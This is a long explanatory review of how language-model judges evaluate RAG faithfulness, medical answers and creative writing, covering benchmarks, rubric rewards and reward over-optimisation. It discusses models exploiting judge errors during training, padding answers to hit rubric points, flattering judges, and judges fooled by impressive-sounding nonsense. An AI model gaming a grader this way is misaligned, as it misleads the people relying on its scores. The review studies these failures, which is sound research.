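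In the original version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every answer. The researchers calculated the percentage of answers that each judge passed and averaged the three percentages. They used several judges because models tend to favour their own answers, here by about 3% on average.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) found that a majority vote of three judges could improve results, but OpenAI's o3-mini alone beat the vote on one question-answering dataset.

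If judges check only whether the document supports an answer, a vague answer can score well. In an example from the benchmark's paper, the question is why revenue fell, and the answer is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This is supported by the document but doesn't answer the question. The same three judges therefore decide whether each answer addresses the request, and if all three find that it doesn't, the answer counts as inaccurate. This lowered the models' scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

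The filter probably misses most evasive answers. Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 450 answers with human labels. The error rates are consistent with such a small drop in scores only if they mean that each judge missed between 63% and 81% of the answers that people had rejected. The filter removes an answer only when all three judges reject it, so it can catch at most about 19% of these answers, the share caught by the weakest judge. This is partly deliberate, because the researchers wanted to remove only the worst answers.

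### The 2025 judges

In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and changed the prompt. They tested the old and new judges on 320 human-labeled answers. The shares of faithful and unfaithful answers in the table are calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Judge | Faithful answers passed | Unfaithful answers caught | Accuracy |
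|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (old) | 99% | 15% | 81% |
| GPT-4o (old) | 88% | 29% | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 79% | 28% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (new) | 83% | 49% | 76% |
| GPT-5 (new) | 73% | 68% | 72% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro has the highest accuracy because it passed nearly every answer and 79% of the answers were faithful. A rule that passed every answer would have an accuracy of 79%, higher than either new judge. Cheng and colleagues sensibly chose the judges by a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful answers. The new judges catch far more unfaithful answers, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still misses half of them, and GPT-5 wrongly fails more than a quarter of the faithful ones.

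The old judges scored higher in the original study, where they caught between 44% and 68% of the unfaithful answers. One likely reason is that Jacovi and colleagues picked the best of seven prompts for each judge and reported its results on the same answers they had used to pick it, which tends to inflate scores. The newer test answers may also contain subtler mistakes.

These error rates make the leaderboard's absolute scores hard to interpret. If the rates were the same on the leaderboard, a model whose answers were all faithful would score only about 78%, so the highest score in December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74%, may be closer to the maximum than it looks. The rates probably aren't exactly the same there, because a model with no faithful answers would then score about 42% before any were removed for evasion, and OpenAI's o3 scored 36%. The two judges also compete on the leaderboard,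 where they came second and third.

### Where the checks go wrong

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. Song and colleagues showed people claims from SAFE and from VeriScore, which extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. People preferred VeriScore's claims 93% of the time. SAFE produced claims such as "3.2 is a number", and it split one statement about a museum into four overlapping claims, so a single mistake could count several times. However, Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, and that step might have removed some of the trivial claims.

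Newer models split text into claims quite accurately. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found only one that misrepresented the original answer. *TriQua* (2026) reports that two judge models accepted more than 99% of the facts extracted from biographies, although a model's check is weaker evidence than a person's. Models still sometimes split too little. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that statements with several parts were repeatedly left whole and passed because the evidence supported some of the parts.

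A correctly split claim can still lose its context. "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" can't be checked without knowing which film it refers to. Of the 410 claims checked by hand, 13 (3.2%) had this problem, making it more common than misrepresentation. Missing context matters most when the system has to search for evidence. On LLM-AggreFact, where the document was already provided, rewriting the sentences to stand alone did not improve GPT-4's scores and slightly lowered those of all three MiniCheck models.

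Missing evidence is probably a bigger problem. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims from model answers against Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 3% and were inconclusive for the other 42%. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so its share of unsupported claims shouldn't be read as the share of false ones. In this sample, only 16 of the 144 unsupported claims had any evidence against them, and for 7 of those the search results conflicted.

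Search results can also mislead. SAFE and VeriScore use Google's short search snippets, which often lack context. FaStFact, a later system that *ElementCheck* (2026) uses as a baseline, collects longer passages from documents to supply that context. Longer passages don't help when the page is out of date, a problem that *Distill and Align Decomposition* identifies as particularly relevant to claims that change over time.

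The judge may also rely on its own memory. In the FActScore study, ChatGPT without Wikipedia passages scored its own biographies at 90.1%, while people scored them at 58.3%. It also ranked them above PerplexityAI's, which were more accurate. A model that writes a false statement in a biography will probably also mark that statement as true when grading. *SAGE* (2025) found the same with short answers. GPT-3.5 rated 81% of its own answers correct without search and 64% with it, and 63% matched the reference answers.

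Search is slow and costs money, so FaStFact lets the judge skip it for claims the judge is already confident about. This is reasonable only if the judge is usually right when it is confident, and ChatGPT's verdicts from memory were unreliable in 2023.

### Clinical summaries

A single invented fact in a fluent medical summary can do harm. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that model judges were unreliable at detecting invented facts in clinical summaries. On some qualities, the judges' scores agreed with experts' scores less closely than did those of BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are.

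Checking claim by claim gave better results. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) developed VeriFact, which compares statements in summaries of hospital stays with the patient's health record. According to the review, it agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 statements, compared with a median of 83% across 13 studies of various tasks.

This fits the idea that narrow questions are easier to judge, but the studies used different texts and judges, so the difference may have other causes. The 89% is also raw agreement, and in another reviewed study, raw agreement of 80% came with a kappa of only 0.59. The choice of human standard can matter even more. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

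VeriFact checks a summary against the patient's record, so it would pass a wrong age or diagnosis if the record contained the same error. Li and colleagues also warn that when models both write and check a summary, their errors can reinforce one another, especially if the models belong to the same family.

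## LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench: judging creative writing

A judge can check a factual claim against a source, but stories have no answer key, because two writers can turn the same prompt into very different stories that are equally good. Researchers therefore have to test judges of creative writing against people's opinions, and the results depend heavily on which people they ask.

### What "creative" means in these tests

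The tests treat creativity as a property of the finished text, and most definitions combine novelty with value. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, name these as the two basic criteria in theories from several fields. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, use two similar definitions: Margaret Boden's, which adds surprise, and Mark Runco's, which requires originality and effectiveness. A text needs both novelty and value to count as creative, which excludes a string of random words (new but worthless) and a good product manual (useful but hardly new).

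These definitions give a judge no way to measure either part, since readers may disagree about what is fresh and what is a cliché. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a practical solution from the psychologist Teresa Amabile, who considered a product creative to the extent that expert raters independently agree that it is. This works only if experts do agree, and the same paper cites a 2004 study that found very high agreement on the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories.

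### The Torrance Test of Creative Writing

The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking measure creativity in people, for example by having them list unusual uses for an object. They score fluency (the number of ideas), flexibility (their variety), originality and elaboration (their detail). *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) adapts these four criteria to short stories. Eight writers and writing teachers suggested 126 measures, which the researchers condensed into 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending feels "natural and earned" and whether the story has turns that are both surprising and appropriate. A story's score is the number of tests it passes.

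The researchers took 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write a story of similar length from a one-sentence summary of each plot. Ten other experts, including literary agents and university teachers, answered the 14 questions about the stories without knowing who wrote each one. Three experts read each story. Their agreement on single questions was moderate, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.41, but their total scores correlated at 0.69.

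The *New Yorker* stories passed 85% of the tests on average, compared with 30% for Claude's stories, 28% for GPT-4's and 9% for GPT-3.5's. This gap probably accounts for part of the experts' agreement on totals, because two experts who agreed only that the *New Yorker* stories were far better would still give fairly similar totals.

The same three models then answered the questions themselves. Their average kappa with the majority of the experts was 0.02 for GPT-3.5, 0.04 for GPT-4 and −0.01 for Claude, so they agreed with the experts about as often as chance would predict. GPT-4 did best on the question about clichés, with a kappa of 0.31. On five questions its kappa rounded to zero, the score a judge gets by giving every story the same answer.

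These models are now several generations old, and 48 stories is a small test set. A larger one would be expensive, since each expert assessment took about half an hour and cost $20. Fein and colleagues used a cheaper source of human opinion.

### LitBench: predicting Reddit votes

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, users post story ideas, others write stories in reply, and readers vote for the ones they like. LitBench pairs two stories written for the same prompt and counts the one with more votes as better. Its test set has 2,480 pairs of stories posted since January 2023, and its training set has 43,827 pairs of older stories.

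Raw vote counts would make poor labels, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs. They required each story to have at least 10 votes and the two counts to differ by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the story posted later, because earlier stories have more time to collect votes. The winner was the longer story in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until winners were longer as often as they were shorter. This way, favoring longer stories would not improve a judge's score.

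They then compared unadapted judges, which received only a prompt, with models trained on the older pairs.

| Judge | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unadapted | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, unadapted | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1, unadapted | 71% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, unadapted | 73% |
| Trained to write reasons, then choose | 72% |
| Trained to choose directly | 78% |
| Trained to score each story separately | 78% |

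The best scorer was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Training on votes raised this small model from well below the best unadapted judge to well above it.

### What the votes measure

Fein and colleagues cite evidence that Reddit users vote for personal and social reasons as well as for a story's quality, and note that these users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. Their filtering experiments show that posting time and story length matter too. A small model trained with no control for posting time levelled off at 65% on the test set, even though it had 395,000 training pairs, nine times as many as the final training set. Another model, trained with control for posting time but not for length, reached 70% and strongly preferred longer stories.

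The researchers also read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour, while many losers felt dry or were confusing. The winners' qualities are real merits, but a literary magazine might rank the same stories differently. In some prompts for unadapted judges, the researchers asked outright which story would get more votes, and a judge could do well at that by knowing what is popular on Reddit.

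Vote totals can also hide large differences between readers. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, cites a study that estimated separate rankings for 115 people who voted on chatbot answers. On average, a voter's ranking had a correlation of 0.04 with the overall ranking. A different rating method gave 0.43, so the first figure may be low partly because of noise in estimating a ranking from one person's votes. Even at 0.43, the overall winner is often not a particular reader's favourite.

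Fein and colleagues tested whether their scorer would also work on AI-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 people compared the scorer's favourite with its least favourite. They chose the favourite 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. The researchers take this to confirm that the training carries over. The result is modest, though, because each pair came from opposite ends of the scorer's ranking and should have been easy to judge. The stories may have been too similar, since only two closely related models wrote them.

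Researchers already rely on judges of this kind. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a judge on Reddit preferences and used it to compare stories from the original and modified versions of a model. A higher win rate shows that the stories moved towards what the judge learned from Reddit. It is weaker evidence that readers would find the stories more creative, because agreement is as low as 57% on AI-written stories.

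### WritingPreferenceBench: trained annotators instead of votes

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) criticises LitBench for mixing preference with popularity and timing, and introduces WritingPreferenceBench as an alternative. The new benchmark has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, all written by AI models. The texts range from fiction and poetry to speeches, advertisements and product manuals, so the benchmark covers more than creative writing in the usual sense.

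Twenty models each wrote five responses to every request. An automatic filter removed about 15% of them because they had serious grammatical errors, had factual inconsistencies or ignored the request. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training then scored responses from 0 to 3, where 3 means creative, 2 competent but predictable, 1 formulaic and 0 fundamentally flawed. A pair of responses entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

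The matching was meant to leave only differences of taste, but it is loose. In English, the preferred responses vary in length about three times as much as the rejected ones. Under the scoring guide, a response in the wrong language can get a 1, which was also the median score of the rejected Chinese responses. Some pairs may therefore still differ in basic quality.

Fourteen unadapted judges averaged 53.9%, which the paper describes as statistically indistinguishable from guessing, but the best of them did better than that. Guessing on 1,200 pairs would rarely score more than 3 percentage points above or below 50%, while ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% in English and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.7%. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% in Chinese, clearly below chance, so its preferences seem to have been opposed to the annotators' rather than random. The average combines judges that partly share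 the annotators' taste with judges that don't.

The paper also stresses how much each judge's accuracy varied by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.0% on English poetry and 34.8% on English scripts. But the published percentages imply only about 25 pairs of poems and 23 pairs of scripts in English, and 11 of each in Chinese. With so few pairs, swings of 10 points or more are to be expected by chance. The judges may still share a preference when it comes to scripts, since 13 of the 14 scored below 50% on the English ones.

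Newer models are not clearly better judges. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a sample of the pairs in both languages. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, GLM-5.1 59.1% and the much older GPT-4o-mini 51.1%. Adding a rubric raised GPT-5.2's score to 57.2% but made almost no difference to most of the others.

### Do written reasons help?

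The LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench papers reach opposite conclusions about whether reasoning helps a model judge creative writing. Fein and colleagues found that training a judge to write out its reasons lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%, or to 74% for the largest models. They suggest that step-by-step reasoning adds noise to judgments of stories. *Beyond Correctness* concludes that judging subjective quality may require such reasoning, because the reward models that write reasons did much better than those that only output a score.

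| Reward model | Writes reasons? | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |

The abstract says that reward models with reasoning "achieve 81.8% accuracy", but that is one model's score in one language. The three models with reasoning average about 65% across both languages. The other group's average of 52.7% is also doubtful. Skywork-Gemma and AceMath have the same English average and identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error. In the eighth genre, they scored 49.0% and 48.0%. Without those two rows, the group's average rises to about 55%.

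A gap of about 10 points remains, but reasoning may explain little of it. The two groups also differ in base models and training data, and AceMath was built to grade mathematics. RM-Mistral, which gives no reasons, did as well in English as the 14-billion-parameter model that does give them. Most of the gap comes from RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, and the paper doesn't isolate why that model did so much better than its two relatives. Another reward model that reasons, RRM-7B, scored only 44.7% in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), apparently on the Chinese pairs. *Beyond Correctness* found no link between reasoning and accuracy among its 14 unadapted judges.

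LitBench offers a cleaner comparison, since its models were trained on the same votes with and without reasons. But GPT-4.1 wrote those reasons, and as a judge it agreed with the votes only 70% of the time. A model trained to imitate GPT-4.1's explanations may also pick up its preferences, and a score of 72% to 74% would be consistent with that. The result is therefore evidence against training on another model's reasons, and weaker evidence about reasoning in general.

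Chen and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning more directly by switching it on and off in the same model, Qwen3-32B, on their sample from WritingPreferenceBench. The model scored 63.9% with reasoning and 61.6% without, a difference of 12 judgments out of 526, which could easily be chance. Reasoning seems to matter much less here than either benchmark paper suggests.

The quality of the reasons may matter more. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, point out that a judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by luck, so a reward for correct choices also reinforces bad reasons. They used critiques written by people to train a second model, which lists the points a good critique should make and checks the judge's critique against them. The judge earns a bonus, when its choice is correct, in proportion to

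critique score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of points the critique gets right, u the number it misses and e the number it gets wrong. A critique that gets three points right, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. This training beat the alternatives on seven benchmarks, including LitBench. Judges trained with the main alternatives also wrote critiques, so the study shows that better reasons help, but not that a judge that gives reasons beats one that doesn't.

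Training on story preferences has a larger and more consistent effect. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) had judges pick the best of four stories, so guessing would score 25%. Training raised the small model Qwen3-8B from 53.5% to 75.0%. GPT-4o, the best existing judge, scored 66.3%. However, four language models proposed many of the "best" stories before people checked them, so the labels may partly reflect the models' preferences.

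### The Bologna study: people against Llama 3.3

In all of these benchmarks, the judge chooses between stories. Tutone and colleagues instead tested a judge that scores stories one at a time. They took 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts and had five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 stories each from other prompts on the forum. They had 115 people rate the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities. The model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, did the same with a separate prompt for each quality. Neither the people nor the judge was told who had written each story.

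| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

People found the two sets about equally creative. The judge gave every AI story full marks for creativity, so its scores can't be used to separate good AI stories from dull ones.

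Tutone and colleagues conclude that their Llama judge is strongly biased towards AI stories. The bias is clearer on novelty, where the judge scored the AI stories 0.70 points higher and people scored them 0.15 higher. The creativity scores alone don't show it, because the judge's gap of 0.10 points is about the same as the people's gap of 0.11, though the judge's scores were so close to the maximum that a larger gap was hardly possible. Llama wrote none of the stories, so this would be a preference for AI writing in general and not only for a judge's own output.

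On the human stories, the judge's creativity scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.23 with people's, and its surprise scores had a correlation of 0.01. The highest correlation was 0.31, for elaboration, which partly depends on how much detail a story contains. If there were no ties, a correlation of 0.23 would mean that the judge ranked about 62% of pairs of stories in the same order as people. That is similar to the weaker judges' rate of agreement with people on LitBench, which uses stories from the same forum.

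The human ratings are also noisy, with only about 2.2 per story, which limits how high any judge's correlation with them could be. Readers could see the stories in English or Italian, and 91% of them were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read one in Italian was reading an AI's wording. That may have made the human and AI stories seem more alike than they were.

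Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge and say that others may be biased to different degrees. Some evidence suggests that other judges also prefer AI stories. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) collected five-sentence stories from 60 people and 60 models. Two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience rated the stories as experts, and 96 other people and three models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) also rated them.

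| Creativity rating, out of 5 | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Other people | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Model judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

Non-experts preferred AI stories, and the model judges preferred them even more strongly, while experts preferred human ones. Non-experts and models both gave higher ratings to stories with more distinct words and lower ratings to stories that differed more from the others in meaning, whereas experts rated those differing stories higher. A developer could therefore report that the model judges agree with human preferences or reverse them, depending on whether non-experts or experts served as the standard.

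The two studies show that Llama 3.3 is not the only judge with this preference, but they don't establish that every current judge has it. The near-perfect scores in Bologna are less general, since the three judges in the earlier study gave human stories an average of 2.41.

### How authorship labels change ratings

Tutone and colleagues were right to hide the authors' identities. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) tested how author labels affect judgments of style. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the story in 30 of these styles, and 556 people and 13 models chose whether GPT-4's version or an English translation of Queneau's better matched the style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped.

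| Chose GPT-4's version | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People's choices shifted by 13.7 percentage points between correct and swapped labels, and the models' choices shifted by 34.3. All 13 models favoured whichever text was labelled as human, and the effect remained when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". In a second experiment, 14 models judged their own and one another's texts, and the shift was 25.8 points.

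The models' explanations changed with the labels too. Claude Sonnet 4 called Queneau's Cockney version "nearly incomprehensible" when it was labeled as AI-written. The models chose GPT-4's Cockney version 23% of the time with correct labels and 90% with swapped ones. In another exercise, which bans the letter "e", GPT-4 used it nine times. The models still chose GPT-4's text 64% of the time when it was labeled as human-written, compared with 29% under the correct label. People chose it less often when the labels were swapped, 18% of the time compared with 39%, although only about 30 people saw each version.

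The task was to match a style, so the shift may be larger or smaller for ratings of creativity. But the result shows that a judge can prefer AI writing when given only the text and still rate the same writing lower when it is labeled as AI. Anyone comparing human and AI stories should therefore remove names and labels before the judge reads them.

An author's name can also sway professional readers. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* recounts how someone retyped Jerzy Kosinski's *Steps*, which had won the National Book Award, and sent it to publishers under a pseudonym. Houghton Mifflin praised the style but rejected the book.

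Readers can still guess who wrote a story after the label is removed. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, experts attributed more than 80% of the GPT stories to AI, and that suspicion may have made them stricter. But it probably doesn't explain the whole result. The *New Yorker* stories passed at least 54 percentage points more of the tests than any model's stories, and Claude's stories passed only 30% even though the experts attributed them to amateur writers more often than to AI.

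## Rubric rewards and high ratings for literary nonsense

The 14 yes-or-no questions that Chakrabarty and colleagues asked about short stories form a simple rubric with equally weighted criteria. Medical rubrics usually give each criterion its own weight. Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in training, where a judge's mistakes do more damage because training pushes the model towards whatever earns points.

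### How HealthBench adds up a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades answers to 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria and assigned each one between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should avoid. A grader model, originally GPT-4.1, reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. A program then adds the points for every criterion met and divides the sum by the highest possible total.

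Suppose someone writes that they have had chest pain for an hour, and an invented rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to call an ambulance | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| Explains possible causes in plain words | 6 | Yes | 6 |
| Asks about breathlessness or sweating | 4 | No | 0 |
| Suggests taking a relative's heart medicine | −8 | Yes | −8 |

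score = (10 + 6 − 8) / (10 + 6 + 4) = 8 / 20 = 40%

In the last row, "met" lowers the score because it means that the answer gave the dangerous advice. If the grader overlooked that advice, this single wrong verdict would double the score to 16/20, or 80%.

Real rubrics are longer. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria on 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. The median overview had 12 criteria and the longest list had 48. About 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. GPT-4.1 judged each criterion in a separate request, more than 41,000 in all, so its verdict on one could not influence the next.

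### The grader and the physicians

OpenAI tested the grader on 34 "consensus" criteria, which are general enough to apply to many conversations. At least two physicians had labelled each of 29,511 answer-criterion pairs as "met" or "not met". OpenAI scored the grader with macro-F1. F1 balances precision and recall, as in SAFE, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't do well by always giving the more common label.

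GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians in OpenAI's test, and *Does the Citation Matter?* reported 0.707 on a sample of 3,000 cases. These scores need to be compared with how well physicians agree with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026), which used the open model Gemma-4-31B as its grader, found 0.698 for Gemma and 0.672 for a physician compared with the others on the same case. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench with a much smaller set of 412 cases, the physicians agreed with one another more (0.728) than the graders agreed with them (0.667 to 0.674). On the larger set, at least, a good grader agrees with a physician about as well as a second physician does.

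That is a modest standard. For *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians judged the same answers from Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6, and agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51. When their verdicts were added up into a score for each of 78 conversations, the two physicians' scores differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks. The score of any single answer is therefore very uncertain, even when a physician grades it.

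Some of this averages out over thousands of answers, but a grader's leniency does not. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, a strict GPT-5.1 judge marked fewer criteria as met than the benchmark's own judge did, for all 11 models tested. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a particular conversation. The size of the gap varied with the type of criterion, so no single correction would make the two graders' scores comparable.

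The physician labels in OpenAI's test cover only the consensus criteria, but 85% of the criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?* were each specific to one conversation. A grader could therefore match physicians on the consensus criteria and still be too generous on most of what makes up the score.

### Errors that no criterion mentions

Even a perfect grader checks only the criteria in the rubric. If an answer invents a drug interaction and no criterion covers drug interactions, the answer loses no points for it. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) identifies invented facts as a blind spot of medical rubrics and describes a way to test for it. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 insert errors into answers that OpenAI's o3 had given to HealthBench questions, then graded the original and altered versions separately. If both versions get the same score, the rubric and its grader have missed the errors.

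Negative criteria help only with mistakes that the physician expected. A claim-by-claim check such as VeriFact starts from the claims in the answer, so it can catch an unexpected invention, but it wouldn't detect that the answer left out the ambulance. Using both seems sensible for medical answers.

### How scores become rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a request, each answer gets a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If four answers get rewards of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, a common method compares each reward with the average of 0.6, then makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely. Over many thousands of requests, the model shifts towards whatever features distinguish high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones.

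For mathematics, a program can calculate the reward by checking the final result. Medical advice and essays have no such check, so rubrics supply the reward instead. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that rubrics also help where a check exists. The check gives full reward to a correct number reached by bad reasoning, but a rubric can penalise the bad steps.

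Physicians can't write criteria for every training example, so Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model do it. The model receives a question and a reference answer and writes criteria in four categories:

- Essential criteria cover facts or safety checks without which the answer is invalid.
- Important criteria cover key reasoning and completeness.
- Optional criteria cover style and extra depth.
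- Pitfall criteria cover common mistakes and omissions.

Each criterion has a weight, and a judge model checks answers from the model in training against the list. In the simplest version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. The prompt describes the reference answer as only guidance and "not necessarily exhaustive". But if the reference contains an error, that error may well become an essential criterion, and training would then reward the model for repeating it.

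Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on its model Kimi K2 describes a version with no outside judge. Kimi K2 writes several answers to an open-ended request and compares them in pairs using rubrics. Some rubrics state general aims such as clarity, and people wrote others for particular kinds of request. Moonshot kept training the model's judging ability on tasks with checkable answers so that its judgments on open-ended tasks would improve too. Self-preference and shared blind spots are obvious dangers because the same model writes and judges the answers.

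Two of Moonshot's rules target easy ways to impress a judge. One forbids opening an answer with praise for the user or the question, and the other forbids remarks about why the answer is good. Moonshot also concedes in its report that the rubrics may favour confident answers to ambiguous questions.

### Over-optimisation

Rules like these address a general problem that researchers call over-optimisation. A judge's score is a stand-in for quality. Early in training the two usually rise together, because the easiest way to score higher is to write better answers. Later, the remaining gains come increasingly from the judge's mistakes, so the score keeps rising while quality levels off and then falls.

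Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the shape of the curve. People's ratings would have been too expensive, so a large reward model stood in for the true standard. Its verdicts served to train smaller reward models, and the researchers then optimised a language model against the small ones while tracking the large one's score. Two formulas fitted the results:

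true gain = d × (α − β × d), when choosing the best of n answers

true gain = d × (α − β × ln d), with reinforcement learning

d measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it started. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the judge's errors reduce it. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the first formula gives a gain of 1.6 at d = 2, a peak of 2.5 at d = 5, 1.6 again at d = 8, and zero at d = 10. Small reward models reached higher peaks when they had more training data or more parameters.

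A developer who watches only the judge's score can't see the peak. Finding it takes a second measure that wasn't used in training, such as regular ratings by people.

Gao and colleagues used reward models that give a single number, so their curves may not hold exactly for rubrics. A detailed rubric leaves less room for empty tricks, but a model can still raise its score by covering every point that a rubric might contain, and an invented fact doesn't lower the score unless a criterion addresses it. Gao and colleagues' formulas also use one model's score as the truth, while on matters like literary quality even human judgments are not that firm a standard.

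### Heilig's nonsense sentences

*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report in The Star, describes an especially odd error that Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich found in how AI models judge literary quality. He tested OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, starting with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a street, it rains, and the man sees a surveillance camera. He then produced increasingly far-fetched variants with words from categories such as parts of the body, film noir and technical jargon. The models rated each text's literary quality from 1 to 10, and he repeated the tests many times.

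The most extreme variants are nearly meaningless. One contains an "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", along with a haemorrhaging corpus and whispering photons. (In theology, the eschaton is the end of the world.) The models rated this text highly, and Heilig found that they consistently preferred nonsense to the plain version. Turning on their reasoning did not eliminate this preference.

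AFP doesn't give the ratings, so the size of the effect is hard to assess. The preference over the plain version is more informative than the high ratings, because a high rating alone can mean very little. For example, the Llama judge that Tutone and colleagues tested gave every AI-written story full marks for creativity.

The comparison with the plain text also has a weakness. The plain text is three flat sentences about a man in the rain, and a reader who had to choose might call the strange version more literary without thinking it good. A stronger test would add a well-written version of the same scene. If the models still ranked the nonsense higher, the plain text's dullness couldn't explain the result.

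Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, took literary passages and weakened one feature at a time, such as vocabulary, rhythm, voice or sentence structure. The models' ratings responded mainly to structure and less to vocabulary. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Heilig's result, even though his variants work largely by swapping in impressive words. The extreme variants also break the sentences into fragments, and adding grand words to a weak passage is not the same as removing good ones from a strong passage. Moëll also found that the reasons models gave did not always match how they scored. If that holds for the GPT models, their explanations for rating the nonsense highly are a poor guide to what caused the ratings.

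Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower GPT's evaluation of it. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved in the research, told AFP that processes with little human oversight could be "ripe for exploitation". He gave the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

### Do people have the same blind spot?

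Shevlin also doubted that people are so different. He expects almost any form of intelligence, including language models, to have biases and blind spots.

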